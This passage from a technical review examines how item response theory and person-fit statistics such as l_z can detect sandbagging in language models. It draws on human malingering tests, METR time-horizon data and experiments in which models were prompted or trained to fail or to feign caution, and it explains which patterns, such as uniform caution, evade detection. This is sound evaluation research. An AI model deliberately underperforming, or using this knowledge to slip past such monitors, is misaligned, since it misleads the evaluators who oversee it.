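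When every calibration model fails an item, its difficulty has no finite best estimate, because raising the estimate always makes the observed failures more probable. Software that assumes a prior distribution of difficulties will return a large but finite number. Some analysts instead drop the item, as Truong and colleagues did with questions that all their models answered identically. That is sensible for fitting the statistical model, but it removes the universal failures from the analysis.

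The ordinary checks on an IRT fit don't reveal a weakness that all the models share. Sun and colleagues refitted their difficulties with one model left out at a time and concluded that 12 models were enough for stable estimates. Their check shows that no single model determines the scale, but if all 12 have the same weakness, removing one leaves 11 that still have it. Adding thousands more models won't help if they learned from similar data. How much this limitation matters in practice depends on how often language models fail on the same questions, which is an empirical matter.

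### Difficulty changes with the language

A question's difficulty also depends on the form in which it is given to the calibration models, including its language. Dhar and colleagues applied their anchoring method, described earlier under differential item functioning, to 400 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test covering many subjects. After aligning the scales, they found that 21.0% of the tested questions were significantly easier or harder in Spanish than in English. The share was between 22% and 27% for French, German, Chinese and Japanese, and 69.1% for Swahili.

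The shifts were large enough to affect residuals noticeably. Across this test and a set of translated mathematics problems, the average shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points for a model whose ability matches the question's difficulty. Among questions with significant shifts, the average was about 38 points. An analyst who applied English difficulties to a Swahili test would therefore find many surprising failures in an ordinary model. Estimating difficulty from Swahili answers would fix that, but it would hide bad translations, which would count as hard questions. All the models in the study had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so larger ones may be less sensitive to language.

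### People's answers

Exam results from people give a scale that no weakness of language models can distort. Unfortunately, they don't predict the models' failures very well.

Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, gave 18 language models 1,053 multiple-choice questions from American school assessments and Cambridge English reading tests. They compared the share of students who answered each question correctly with the probability each model assigned to the correct option. Agreement was best on reading questions for lower-intermediate learners of English, where correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.56 depending on the model. Most other correlations were weaker. In a related analysis using the exams' own IRT estimates, some models were significantly *more* confident on fourth-grade history questions that students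 found harder. These results are close to a best case for the models, because Säuberli and colleagues had already adjusted how sharply each model concentrated its probability to match the students' answers to the same questions.

Kordi and colleagues compared their IRT difficulties with several stand-ins for human difficulty that are easier to obtain, including school grade, expert ratings, number of reasoning steps, question length and answer length. The highest rank correlations were 0.56 for answer length on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 0.49 for reasoning steps on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. But neither measure worked consistently. The correlation was −0.08 for reasoning steps on MATH and −0.28 for answer length on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Most of the other correlations were weak or absent, and Kordi and colleagues conclude that what is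 hard for language models differs from what is hard for people.

Some of this disagreement probably comes from crude labels, since an expert who sorts questions into easy, medium and hard can't reproduce a fine-grained ranking of a thousand items. But Säuberli and colleagues used student pass rates, which aren't that crude, and those didn't do much better.

So human difficulty has the opposite fault to model-based difficulty. It flags every weakness peculiar to language models as an anomaly, like the vowel-counting item in the table, and every peculiar strength too, like the treaty item. An evaluator checking whether one model was sandbagging would have to find the evidence among many flags that any language model would set off. An evaluator checking whether language models as a group share a weakness would need those flags.

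### Working time

The most successful human measure so far is how long a task takes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses it to measure progress in software work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, from choosing the right file, which takes a person about 3 seconds, to projects of up to 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of them and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length, t. Then they ran each AI agent about eight times per task and fitted

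P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

This is the two-parameter formula with log t as difficulty and log h as ability. Here h is the agent's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Unlike in ordinary IRT, difficulty comes entirely from people, so no agent's horizon depends on how other agents did, and shared failures stay visible. Also unlike in ordinary IRT, the slope β belongs to the agent rather than the task.

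The slopes are fairly shallow. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time is roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon. By the formula, an agent succeeds on about 88% of tasks a tenth as long as its 50% horizon and fails about one in eight, so a single failure on a task much shorter than the horizon is weak evidence of anything unusual.

Task length explained about 80% of the variation between tasks in the agents' average success rate. *BRIDGE* (2026) found much the same when it used IRT to estimate difficulty from AI answers. On METR's tasks, the logarithm of human time accounted for 81% of the variation in those estimates. The relationship was weaker on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, where predicted times accounted for 45% of the variation in recorded human times, although 92% of the predictions were within a factor of two.

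These figures slightly overstate how well the method works, because the METR tasks range from seconds to days, and almost any sensible measure of effort would separate the two ends. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 METR tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and log time. Their curve is close to straight in most places but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take people half an hour are, on average, barely harder for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. METR's formula uses a straight line throughout, so in that region it makes failures on the shorter tasks look more surprising than they are. Nguyen and Fithian also cite earlier work in which human time predicted AI success poorly on video understanding and on a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

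One possible reason for the flat stretch is that the recorded times include more than solving the task. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

Time-based difficulty estimates also depend on whose time we use. On a handful of real issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. One issue, which involved writing simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 93. The o1 model, which had a horizon of 39 minutes, failed it in all eight attempts. With the typical slope above, o1 should succeed 85% of the time on a 5-minute task and 32% of the time on a 93-minute one, so its failures are very odd if we use the maintainer's time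 but not especially odd if we use the contractor's. Kwa and colleagues found that contractor time fitted the models' results better, perhaps because models, like contractors, start without knowledge of the codebase.

In the larger set of tasks that Nguyen and Fithian analysed, 29% relied on an expert's estimate of how long the task takes because METR had no valid timing. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through METR's calculation. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR can tolerate noisy difficulties because it mainly cares about that rate, but they are a problem for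 an analyst asking whether a failure on one task is suspicious, since nothing averages out the error in that task's length.

### The messiness check

Kwa and colleagues also tested whether task length leaves out something systematic. They gave each task one point for each feature it had, out of 16 that make real work messy, such as a novel situation, a limited resource or the need to coordinate in real time. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8. They estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

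They then took each task's observed success rate, subtracted the rate predicted from its length, and compared this residual with the messiness score. This is the residual analysis of the previous section, averaged over agents. Each extra point of messiness was associated with a residual about 8 percentage points lower, and messiness accounted for a quarter of the variation in the residuals. At that rate, if two tasks take people equally long but one has five more messy features, its success rate would be about 40 points lower.

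Estimating difficulty from the agents' own results would have hidden this effect, because messy tasks would have counted as harder. One weakness of the check is that METR's researchers picked features they expected to affect AI performance, having already noticed agents struggling with messy work, so the test was not fully independent of the failures it was meant to explain. Messiness also did not prevent agents from improving. On tasks under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half.

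Agents have since become much stronger. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, describes progress as rapid and increasingly hard to measure. Agents are still weaker at work that calls for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If these failures share something besides the length of the work, difficulty estimates based only on human time won't capture it.

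### Ratings and predictions from the item itself

The third source needs no test-takers. ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels, is a set of test questions with ratings of what each one requires. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces 18 rubrics for these ratings, each running from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, with sample questions for every level. Eleven rubrics cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. For example, a puzzle about what Sally believes after someone moves her marble might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

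Running a language model on these questions shows how its success rate falls as each demand rises, which gives its ability on each scale. In a four-scale example from Zhou and colleagues, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low. IRT with a single difficulty can predict the failure but doesn't show which ability was too low. The demand ratings also don't depend on which models are in the sample.

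Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical model, called an assessor, on the demand ratings and each language model's past results. Across 15 language models, it predicted success on individual questions better than assessors that worked from the raw text, especially on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the same ratings to predict the risk of failure before a language model answers.

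ADeLe keeps other models' failures out of the difficulty scale, but a model's own systematic failures can still affect its predicted results through its ability profile. Suppose a model sandbags on chemistry. Its results on questions that need scientific knowledge get worse, its estimated ability on that scale drops, and the assessor comes to predict the failures. As with slices, the remedy is to estimate the profile without the suspect questions. Causes that no rubric covers, such as an odd answer format, should stay in the residuals. Rating mistakes will stay there too, and because a language model does the rating, it may miss a demand that other language models also miss.

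Truong and colleagues trained a model to predict, from a question's wording, the difficulty that best explains how the calibration models answered it. A new question can then be given a difficulty before any model has attempted it. They report results similar to those of a full calibration at a much lower cost. Because the predictor learns from models' answers, it also learns their shared weaknesses when these can be predicted from the wording. If every calibration model is bad at counting letters, the predictor will rate a new letter-counting question as hard.

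The predictor can help reveal faults that don't show in a question's wording. An easy question with a wrong answer key reads like any other easy question, so the predictor should rate it as easy, and strong models' failures on it will stand out. A full calibration would hide the error by recording the question as hard. Human pass rates would hide it too, because people's correct answers would be scored against the same wrong key.

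### Comparing two sources

Disagreement between sources can therefore narrow down the cause of a failure. Nguyen and Fithian's analysis contains a convenient way to measure it. They split the difficulty of each task into parts:

difficulty = f(log t) + family effect + task effect

The first part is the difficulty that the fitted curve f predicts from human working time. Closely related tasks share the family effect, and the task effect is whatever remains. The AI systems' results determine both effects, so a large positive effect means that the task is harder for AI systems in general than its human working time suggests.

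Suppose a model fails a task that takes people a minute. If the task effect is large and positive, most other AI systems failed too, so the scoring program and any shared weakness are the first things to check. If both effects are near zero, the other systems mostly performed as the task's length predicts, and the explanation is more likely to lie in this model or in bad luck. Human time alone would flag the failure in both cases, but model-based difficulty would flag it only in the second.

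## Experiments in which people and models fail on purpose

To test whether a statistic detects deliberate failure, researchers need failures they know are deliberate. The simplest method is to ask a person or a language model to fail and compare the results with those from honest attempts. Psychologists did this long before anyone tried it on language models, because some people fake memory loss or brain damage to win compensation or escape prosecution.

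### People who feign impairment

The classic test for feigning offers two options per question. People who remember nothing should still get about half the questions right by guessing, so a score well below half suggests that they know the answers and are avoiding them. *Assessment of feigned cognitive impairment in severe traumatic brain injury patients* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2016) describes a case from 1987 in which a woman had to say whether she had just seen a black pen or a yellow pencil. She was right 37 times in 100, and someone guessing would score that low about once in 170 tests.

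Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019), in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, report that in laboratory studies forced-choice tests catch 40% to 60% of feigners and wrongly flag about 5% of honest people. The tests miss so many feigners because people feign in different ways. About 40% say afterwards that they chose wrong answers, but 45% to 50% say they mixed right and wrong answers so that their score would look like guessing.

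A performance curve, which plots one person's accuracy against item difficulty, gives the tester more information. When people answer honestly, their accuracy falls gradually as items get harder. Some of their curves fall earlier or more steeply than others, but on a two-option test they should all level off near 50%, where everyone is guessing.

In 1991 Frederick and Foster gave people 100 puzzles about relationships among abstract figures. As Orthey and colleagues describe the test, even patients with real cognitive impairment could solve the easiest puzzles, and even healthy people could only guess at the hardest. People feigning impairment did worse than chance on the easy puzzles, so they had large negative residuals on items that nearly everyone passes. They moved towards chance on the hard puzzles, which makes sense because people can deliberately avoid a right answer only if they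 know it.

Frederick later developed this idea into a clinical test with 100 picture puzzles and 78 vocabulary questions. Gamache reviews the test in *Validity Indicator Profile resources*. Six indicators measure how far a person's answers depart from the expected curve. In a validation study, the picture puzzles flagged all 50 sets of random answers generated by a computer and 75% of the people whom the researchers had coached to feign. They flagged only 45% of the patients suspected of malingering, but that figure is hard to interpret because a clinician's suspicion or a failed screening test was enough to put a patient in that group, so some of them may have been honest.

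The same puzzles flagged 16 of 61 patients with well-documented brain injuries. The test classed 14 of the 16 as careless rather than feigning, but their results show that an odd curve can have innocent causes in people as well as in language models. Gamache also notes that honest people get only about 30% of the hardest questions right, because those questions include tempting wrong options. Accuracy below 50% is therefore a sign of avoidance only on questions where honest people do better than that.

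### When the total score is enough

Analyzing the difficulty pattern is not always worth the effort. Liu and colleagues developed the Forced-choice Graphics Memory Test, in which a person sees a black-and-white design for five seconds and, five seconds later, chooses which of two designs it was. The two designs look quite different in the 12 easy items and similar in the 12 hard ones. The table gives the average number of correct answers in four groups.

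| Group | People | Easy items (of 12) | Hard items (of 12) | Total (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, honest | 40 | 12.0 | 11.9 | 23.9 |
| Brain-injured, honest | 40 | 11.7 | 10.8 | 22.5 |
| Healthy, feigning on request | 40 | 8.2 | 4.0 | 12.2 |
| Brain-injured, malingering | 30 | 7.9 | 3.7 | 11.6 |

Liu and colleagues used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well each score separates feigners from honest people. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen feigner scores lower than a randomly chosen honest person. It was 0.97 for the total score, 0.95 for the easy items alone and 0.96 for the hard items alone. These values are too close to rank with confidence, so splitting the test by difficulty did not improve detection. A total below 18 identified 95% of the healthy feigners and 93% of the malingering patients, and wrongly flagged 5% of the honest patients.

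These figures probably overstate how well the test works. Patients counted as malingering only if they had scored significantly below chance on a very similar memory test that used numbers instead of designs, and as honest only if they had passed it. The comparison therefore excluded subtler feigners, who aim for a score that looks like guessing.

The total score detects deliberate failure so well here because honest people rarely fail. Even patients with severe brain injuries averaged 22.5 out of 24, so a score of 12 is suspicious regardless of which questions were missed. On most language model benchmarks, honest models' scores range from low to high, so a low total is weak evidence of deliberate failure unless the evaluator already knows roughly what the model can do.

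The feigners in this study also behaved differently from Frederick and Foster's. They got about two thirds of the easy items right, which is better than chance, but only about a third of the hard ones, which is worse than chance. This may be partly because healthy people got 99% of the hard items right, so feigners usually knew the answer and could avoid it, whereas no one could solve Frederick and Foster's hardest puzzles. That doesn't explain the difference on easy items, where the two groups of feigners may have had different ideas about what an impaired person gets wrong.

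How hard a task looks seems to matter to feigners. Orthey and colleagues describe a suspected malingerer who had to remember a number for 5, 10 or 15 seconds. A five-year-old did better than chance at all three delays. The patient scored at chance at the shortest delay and below chance at the two longer ones, as if adjusting their performance to how hard the task looked.

Orthey and colleagues then tested this idea on 73 students who were pretending to be red-green colour-blind. All of them said afterwards that they had tried to mix right and wrong answers at random. On each of 100 trials, they had to pick which of two rectangles was green. For 36 of the students, the rectangles varied from solid to nearly transparent, which would make no difference to someone who really can't tell red from green. Ten of the 36 showed a significant link between how solid the colours were and whether they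 answered correctly (28%, compared with the 5% expected from guessing). Four of the ten did worse on the solid colours. The other six did better, so an evaluator who looked only for failures on apparently easy trials would have missed them.

The other 37 students saw only solid colours, and they were detectable in a different way. People who try to produce a random sequence switch between options too often, about 60% of the time compared with 50% for a fair coin. The number of switches between right and wrong answers separated these students from simulated guessers with an AUC of 0.69, while the number of correct answers had an AUC of 0.53, which is about chance.

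Psychologists also use person-fit statistics on ordinary ability tests, but mostly for purposes other than detecting feigning. *Model-Based Person Fit Statistics Applied to the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale IV* proposes one for a standard intelligence test as a complement to tests for feigning.

### Models told to be as cautious as possible

In August 2026, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, two of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI, reported a comparable experiment on language models. They used 196 requests from HarmBench. Ability here means a tendency to refuse harmful requests, so a difficult item is one that few models refuse.

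Their cutoff for l_z, set to flag 10% of 171 models running normally, was −0.87. The tenth percentile of a standard normal curve is −1.28, a stricter cutoff that would probably have caught fewer of the altered runs.

To create those runs, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues added a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's request, telling the model that it was being evaluated and should behave with maximum caution. They framed the instruction in three ways (plain, persona and incentive) and varied its scope, so that the caution applied to every request, only to the category of harm in which the model was weakest, or only to requests containing a trigger phrase. The detection method had neither the model's normal answers nor labels showing which runs had been altered.

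These prompts made the models refuse more, so they scored as safer than they normally are. The study had the models feign safety rather than incapacity. This still counts as sandbagging in the sense used here, because the scores don't reflect what the models would normally do, and it is a serious problem for an evaluator who wants to know how a model behaves when nobody is testing it.

The table shows how many runs l_z flagged.

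| Where the caution applied | Plain | Persona | Incentive | All framings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest harm category | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 28 of 31 (90%) |
| Requests with the trigger phrase | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| Every request | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 11 of 31 (35%) |

Person-fit flagged nearly all of the runs with selective caution but missed about two thirds of those with uniform caution. Under the plain and persona framings, it flagged 4 of 21 uniform runs, not much above the false-alarm rate. The number of items made little difference. With 100 randomly chosen requests and the plain framing, it flagged 11 of 11 runs for the weakest category and 1 of 11 for uniform caution.

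### Why uniform caution looks like a different ability

In the item response model, the chance of refusal depends on θ − b, the gap between ability and difficulty. A prompt that widens this gap by the same amount on every request has the same effect as raising θ by that amount. Fitting the model then gives a higher estimate of θ that accounts for all the extra refusals, so l_z cannot detect the prompt's effect.

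Suppose a test has 50 requests of difficulty −1, which most models refuse, and 50 of difficulty +1, which most models answer. Suppose also that the language model being tested normally has an ability of 0.

| Run | Refused, difficulty −1 | Refused, difficulty +1 | Estimated ability | l_z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 37 of 50 | 13 of 50 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Cautious on every request | 47 of 50 | 33 of 50 | 1.7 | +0.1 |
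| Cautious in one category | 37 of 50 | 21 of 50 | 0.4 | −1.4 |

The uniformly cautious run has 30 extra refusals, yet it looks as ordinary as the normal run because a stricter model would behave the same way. In the last row, the caution covers a category of ten difficult requests. The model normally refuses two of them and now refuses all ten, which adds only eight refusals, but it still answers 13 of the requests that most models refuse. A model strict enough to refuse 21 of the difficult requests should have refused more of the easier ones, so l_z falls well below the cutoff of −0.87.

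The incentive framing may have been easier to detect because it didn't raise caution evenly. It was detected seven times out of ten, which suggests that the prompt's effect was less uniform than its application.

### Comparing a model with its past

If a uniform change looks like a different ability, we can look for it by checking whether a model's estimated ability has changed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability from a 40-item test and compared it with an earlier estimate for the same model. They flagged a run when the shift was larger than the smallest difference that 40 items can detect at that ability level.

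Uniform caution raised ability by a median of 1.69 units and a maximum of 3.94. On a request with a discrimination of 1, a rise of 1.69 takes a model from refusing 50% of the time to 84%. The selective prompts moved ability by only 0.24 to 0.35, much like the one-category run in the example. The comparison flagged 84% of the uniform runs, including every plain and persona run that l_z had missed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues detected 94% to 97% of the runs in every scope when they counted a run as caught if either test flagged it.

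The total score had the same advantage in the graphics memory test. Once the evaluator knows what an honest result looks like, the size of the change can be enough. The 94–97% therefore depends on having an honest earlier result. If the model was already unusually cautious in earlier tests, the old and new estimates will agree and the comparison won't reveal a change. Combining two alarms can also only add to the number of genuine models flagged.

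Evaluators also can't tell from a change in ability alone why it happened. Companies usually offer models through an API, an interface for other software, and they can alter the system behind it without changing the model's name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found one such service whose results on 33.6% of the items in TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, differed from those two months earlier. Ordinary variation between runs would account for 2.0%. An evaluator who compared abilities across those two months might have suspected sandbagging when the provider had changed something.

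### How far the detection rates carry

The detection rates are imprecise because each scope had about 30 runs. If the runs are independent, 28 detections out of 31 is compatible with a true rate of about 74% to 98%, and 11 out of 31 with about 19% to 55%. All the runs also used the same part of one benchmark.

The larger doubt is that models following a cautious prompt may not resemble the ones evaluators worry about. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say in their summary of the study that prompted models are likely easier to catch than models trained to vary their behaviour adversarially, and in the abstract they claim only to detect "naive sandbagging".

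The rates may not carry over to feigned incapacity. In principle l_z works in both directions, since it penalises unexpected failures on easy items as well as unexpected passes on hard ones. But a model can refuse any request, while a model hiding its ability can only fake failure on questions it could have answered. The planted answers will therefore fall on different items, and there may be fewer of them. Finding out how models fail when they try to look incapable takes a separate experiment.

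### Small models told to get answers wrong

Three studies from April 2026 come closer to the human experiments, because they asked models to score badly on questions with known answers. The first, *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026), applied the pen-and-pencil logic to three small models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. The questions came from MMLU-Pro and had ten options, so guessing gives 10% accuracy. Each model was told to underperform deliberately and act like a much weaker model, and answered 500 questions in each of four subjects (physics, law, psychology and economics).

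Before running the study, Cacioli decided to continue with the approach only if at least 3 of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below chance. None did. The lowest accuracy was 15.6%, for Llama on law.

Qwen and Phi mostly did not follow the instruction to do badly, and gave the same answer as before on 61% to 89% of questions, depending on the subject. Llama's scores dropped because it favored two options regardless of which answer was right, choosing E 32% of the time and F 26% of the time. It was not avoiding the right answers. On physics questions whose correct answer was E, its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points when the prompt told it to do badly.

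At least two of the models could avoid right answers. When Cacioli told the models to pick the least likely option, Phi's accuracy fell to between 3.0% and 8.4%, and Qwen's fell to between 2.4% and 5.4% in every subject except law. Llama's stayed above 10%. The original result therefore reflects how these models interpreted "underperform" more than it reflects the logic of below-chance testing, which still works when a model does avoid the right answer.

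Llama's preference for E might have come from the way the benchmark arranges its options. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this by rotating the options so that every answer moved to a different letter. When told to underperform, Llama chose E on 51% of the questions in the original order and 50% after the rotation. With the options rotated, it was right 72.1% of the time when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A. Its normal accuracy was 38%.

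The evidence for individual questions was weaker. Cacioli predicted that Llama would keep the same letter on more than half of the questions after the rotation, but it did so on only 37%. On 20% it chose the same content under its new letter, and on 43% it did neither. The model has a stable overall preference for certain positions, but its answer to a given question depends partly on what the options say. Llama was the only one of the three models that complied enough to be informative.

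### Whether the planted failures followed difficulty

A strong preference for one letter should affect easy and hard questions alike, because the letter of the right answer is unrelated to the question's difficulty. The performance curve of a model that always answers E would be flat.

The third study, *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (Cacioli, 2026), gave Llama-3-8B and the newer Llama-3.1-8B the same 2,000 questions under several instructions. It counted a question as difficult for a model if that model had got it wrong when answering honestly. Under a plain instruction to underperform, both models were still less accurate on difficult questions, with a correlation of about −0.37 between difficulty and accuracy. For Llama-3-8B, this implies about 41% accuracy on questions it had answered correctly before and about 10%, the rate of guessing,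 on the rest. So the model was still using some of its knowledge, even though it chose the same letter on half of the questions.

This correlation is weaker evidence of sensitivity to difficulty than it seems, because a model that kept a random 40% of its honest answers and guessed on the rest would show much the same correlation without losing hard questions any faster than easy ones. To see how accuracy changes with difficulty, the evaluator needs difficulty estimates from other models, as in IRT.

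The results depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. When Cacioli gave the models only a vague instruction to do badly, their accuracy fell less (to 30% for Llama-3-8B and 33% for Llama-3.1-8B) and followed difficulty more closely. When told to work out the right answer first and then choose another, Llama-3-8B picked option I on 99.9% of the questions and Llama-3.1-8B on 87%, and accuracy was no longer linked to difficulty. Both models also chose I every time when the prompt gave only the answer format and no question, so they seem to have stopped using the question under this instruction.

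### Stronger models and trained weakness

Larger models fail differently. Gan and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to answer 250 four-option questions at a stated fraction of their ability, and neither could hit the target. When asked for 60%, Claude scored 98% and Gemini 92%. When asked for 40%, they scored 22% and 13%. At the lowest levels tested, 20% for Claude and 30% for Gemini, each answered only 3 of the 250 questions correctly (1.2%).

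A model that ignored the questions could expect to score at least 23.7%, because the correct answer was D on 23.7% of the questions and each other letter at least as often. A score of 1.2% means that the model was using the right answers to avoid them, which Cacioli had looked for in the small models and not found. Gan and colleagues point out that this is evidence about how the model answered, not about its intent. In this experiment, the intent was the experimenters'. Person-fit statistics would miss this case, since a model that fails nearly every question hardly ever passes a hard one after failing an easy one.

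Besides prompting models to fail, Gan and colleagues trained one, Qwen3.5-4B, to imitate the answers of a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B. They then adjusted the strength of the effect until the two had similar scores, divided the questions into three groups by IRT difficulty, and compared accuracy in each group.

| Model | Overall | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 89% | 98% | 95% | 62% |
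| The same model, weakened | 75% | 78% | 80% | 41% |
| Naturally weaker model | 73% | 83% | 87% | 15% |

The weakened model missed more easy questions and fewer hard ones than the naturally weaker model, so its performance curve is too flat for its score. As with Llama, the main reason is that the weakened model favored one letter. It chose D 46% of the time, while the naturally weaker model chose no letter more than 28% of the time. Choosing D by habit makes a model miss easy questions as well as hard ones.

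The table probably exaggerates the contrast, though. The difficulty estimates came from only six models, each run at two settings, and the naturally weaker model was one of the six. Its own failures helped determine which questions counted as hard, so it was bound to do badly on them. The original model was also one of the six, which explains some of its steep decline. The weakened model's failures did not affect the estimates. A fairer comparison would estimate difficulty without any of these three models.

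The flat curve also appeared only on multiple-choice questions. When the task was to call software tools with the right arguments, the deliberately weakened model made more errors as difficulty increased, and its errors closely resembled those of the weaker model. A test that looks only for departures from the difficulty order will not flag a model that fails on purpose in this way.

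## How ordinary models depart from the difficulty order

A test for deliberate failure is useful only if it rarely flags models that are not failing deliberately. The evaluator therefore needs to know how often ordinary models miss easy questions and answer hard ones correctly without being told to.

The difficulty order mostly holds over large groups of questions. *Zipbench* (2026), a paper on shrinking benchmarks, includes repeated runs of 20 language models on each of four well-known tests. Each model's accuracy was high on easy questions, dropped near a difficulty threshold specific to that model, and was low on harder questions. Stronger models had higher thresholds.

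Results on single questions are less orderly. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) tested ten recent models on spatial and physical reasoning about images. The two hardest questions each had only one solver, and these two models ranked seventh and fourth overall. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 missed both questions. IRT predicts such results, even though they look like misfit. If the best model has a 15% chance of solving a question and the other nine have 8% each, a lone solver will be one of those nine about 82% of the time.

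### Seventy-one models on medical questions

MedIRT, which Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, shows ordinary misfit in more detail. They took 1,100 multiple-choice questions from three medical question banks, 100 for each of 11 topics in the US medical licensing exam. They used factor analysis to check whether the questions on each topic measured a single ability, and dropped those that didn't fit. That left 645, from 31 on communication skills to 69 on biostatistics. For each topic, they fitted a two-parameter item response model to the answers of 71 language models, the newest from August 2025.

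When Luo and colleagues hid a fifth of the answers, the fitted item response models predicted 83.3% of them correctly, compared with 81.2% without the screening. About one answer in six went against the prediction. Most of those answers need no special explanation, because a language model with a 60% chance of answering a question correctly is predicted to pass but will still fail 40% of the time.

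To look for stranger patterns, Luo and colleagues sorted the questions into five tiers, from extremely easy to extremely hard. Most of the 15 weakest models did steadily worse as the questions got harder. Mistral-7B, for example, fell from 73.1% on the easiest tier to 2.6% on the hardest. Four of the 15 did better on one tier than on the next easier one. The clearest case was a version of CodeLlama built for programming, which scored 9.6% on easy questions and 13.7% on medium ones.

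Some of the best models showed reversals too. Codex-mini, ranked third, scored 88.5% on the easiest tier and 98.1% on the next. Of the 71 models, 30 had at least one reversal, and five more had equal scores on two neighbouring tiers. One model had two reversals, so the table adds up to 31.

| Where accuracy rose | Models | Their overall ranks | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely easy to easy | 19 | 3 to 39 | 9.6 points |
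| Easy to medium | 1 | 71 | 4.1 points |
| Hard to extremely hard | 11 | 19 to 69 | 19.8 points |

Strong models' reversals were mostly among the easiest tiers and weak models' among the hardest, where chance should produce them. A strong model gets nearly everything right in both of the easiest tiers, so a few unlucky misses can make it score lower on the easier one. Likewise, a few lucky passes can reverse the order of the hardest tiers for a weak model, which fails nearly everything in them.

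Whether chance can explain codex-mini's result depends on how many questions each tier held, which Luo and colleagues don't state. The percentages fit 26 questions in the easiest tier and 208 in the next, which would mean codex-mini missed three in the easiest tier and four in the next. If those seven misses were spread at random across the two tiers, at least three would be in the easiest tier about 3% of the time. Among 71 models, one or two results like that would not be surprising. But the percentages also fit an easiest tier of 104 questions, and chance would then produce a gap this large less than once in 1,000 times.

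The largest rise, 19.8 points for Llama 3.2 3B, is harder to attribute to chance. A check of the model's answers could show whether it favours a particular letter, as a related Llama model did in Cacioli's sandbagging experiments.

The item response model can also predict a reversal. Suppose one question has difficulty −2 and discrimination 0.5, and another has difficulty −1 and discrimination 2. A weak model at ability −1.6 passes the first 55% of the time and the second 23% of the time. A strong model at ability 2, close to codex-mini's average, passes the first 88% of the time and the second 99.8% of the time. The question with the lower difficulty is harder for the strong model because success on it rises so slowly with ability. Comparing tiers does not account for this, but person-fit statistics such as l_z do, because they use each question's own curve.

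Nineteen models reversed at the same place, which also suggests that the questions are part of the cause. A few easy questions with low discrimination or wrong answer keys would lower the scores of many strong models at once.

### Why weak models look odd more often

Luo and colleagues also computed l_z, which they call Zh, for every model on every topic, and flagged values below −1.96. They found flagged cases at all levels of ability, but models with an ability below −1 on a topic had a much wider spread of values and a longer negative tail.

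If l_z followed a normal curve, 2.5% of ordinary results would fall below −1.96. With 71 models and 11 topics, about 20 results would be flagged even if there were no misfit. The true number could be higher or lower, because short tests and estimated abilities both distort l_z.

Guessing could explain some of the excess among weak models, because the two-parameter formula has no guessing floor. For a question with difficulty 1 and discrimination 1.5, the formula gives a model at ability −1.5 a 2% chance of success, while blind guessing among four options would succeed 25% of the time. Each lucky guess counts as a surprising pass. But not every weak model behaves as if it were guessing blindly. Mistral-7B scored 2.6% on the hardest tier, far below chance, so it must have picked some wrong options more often than chance.

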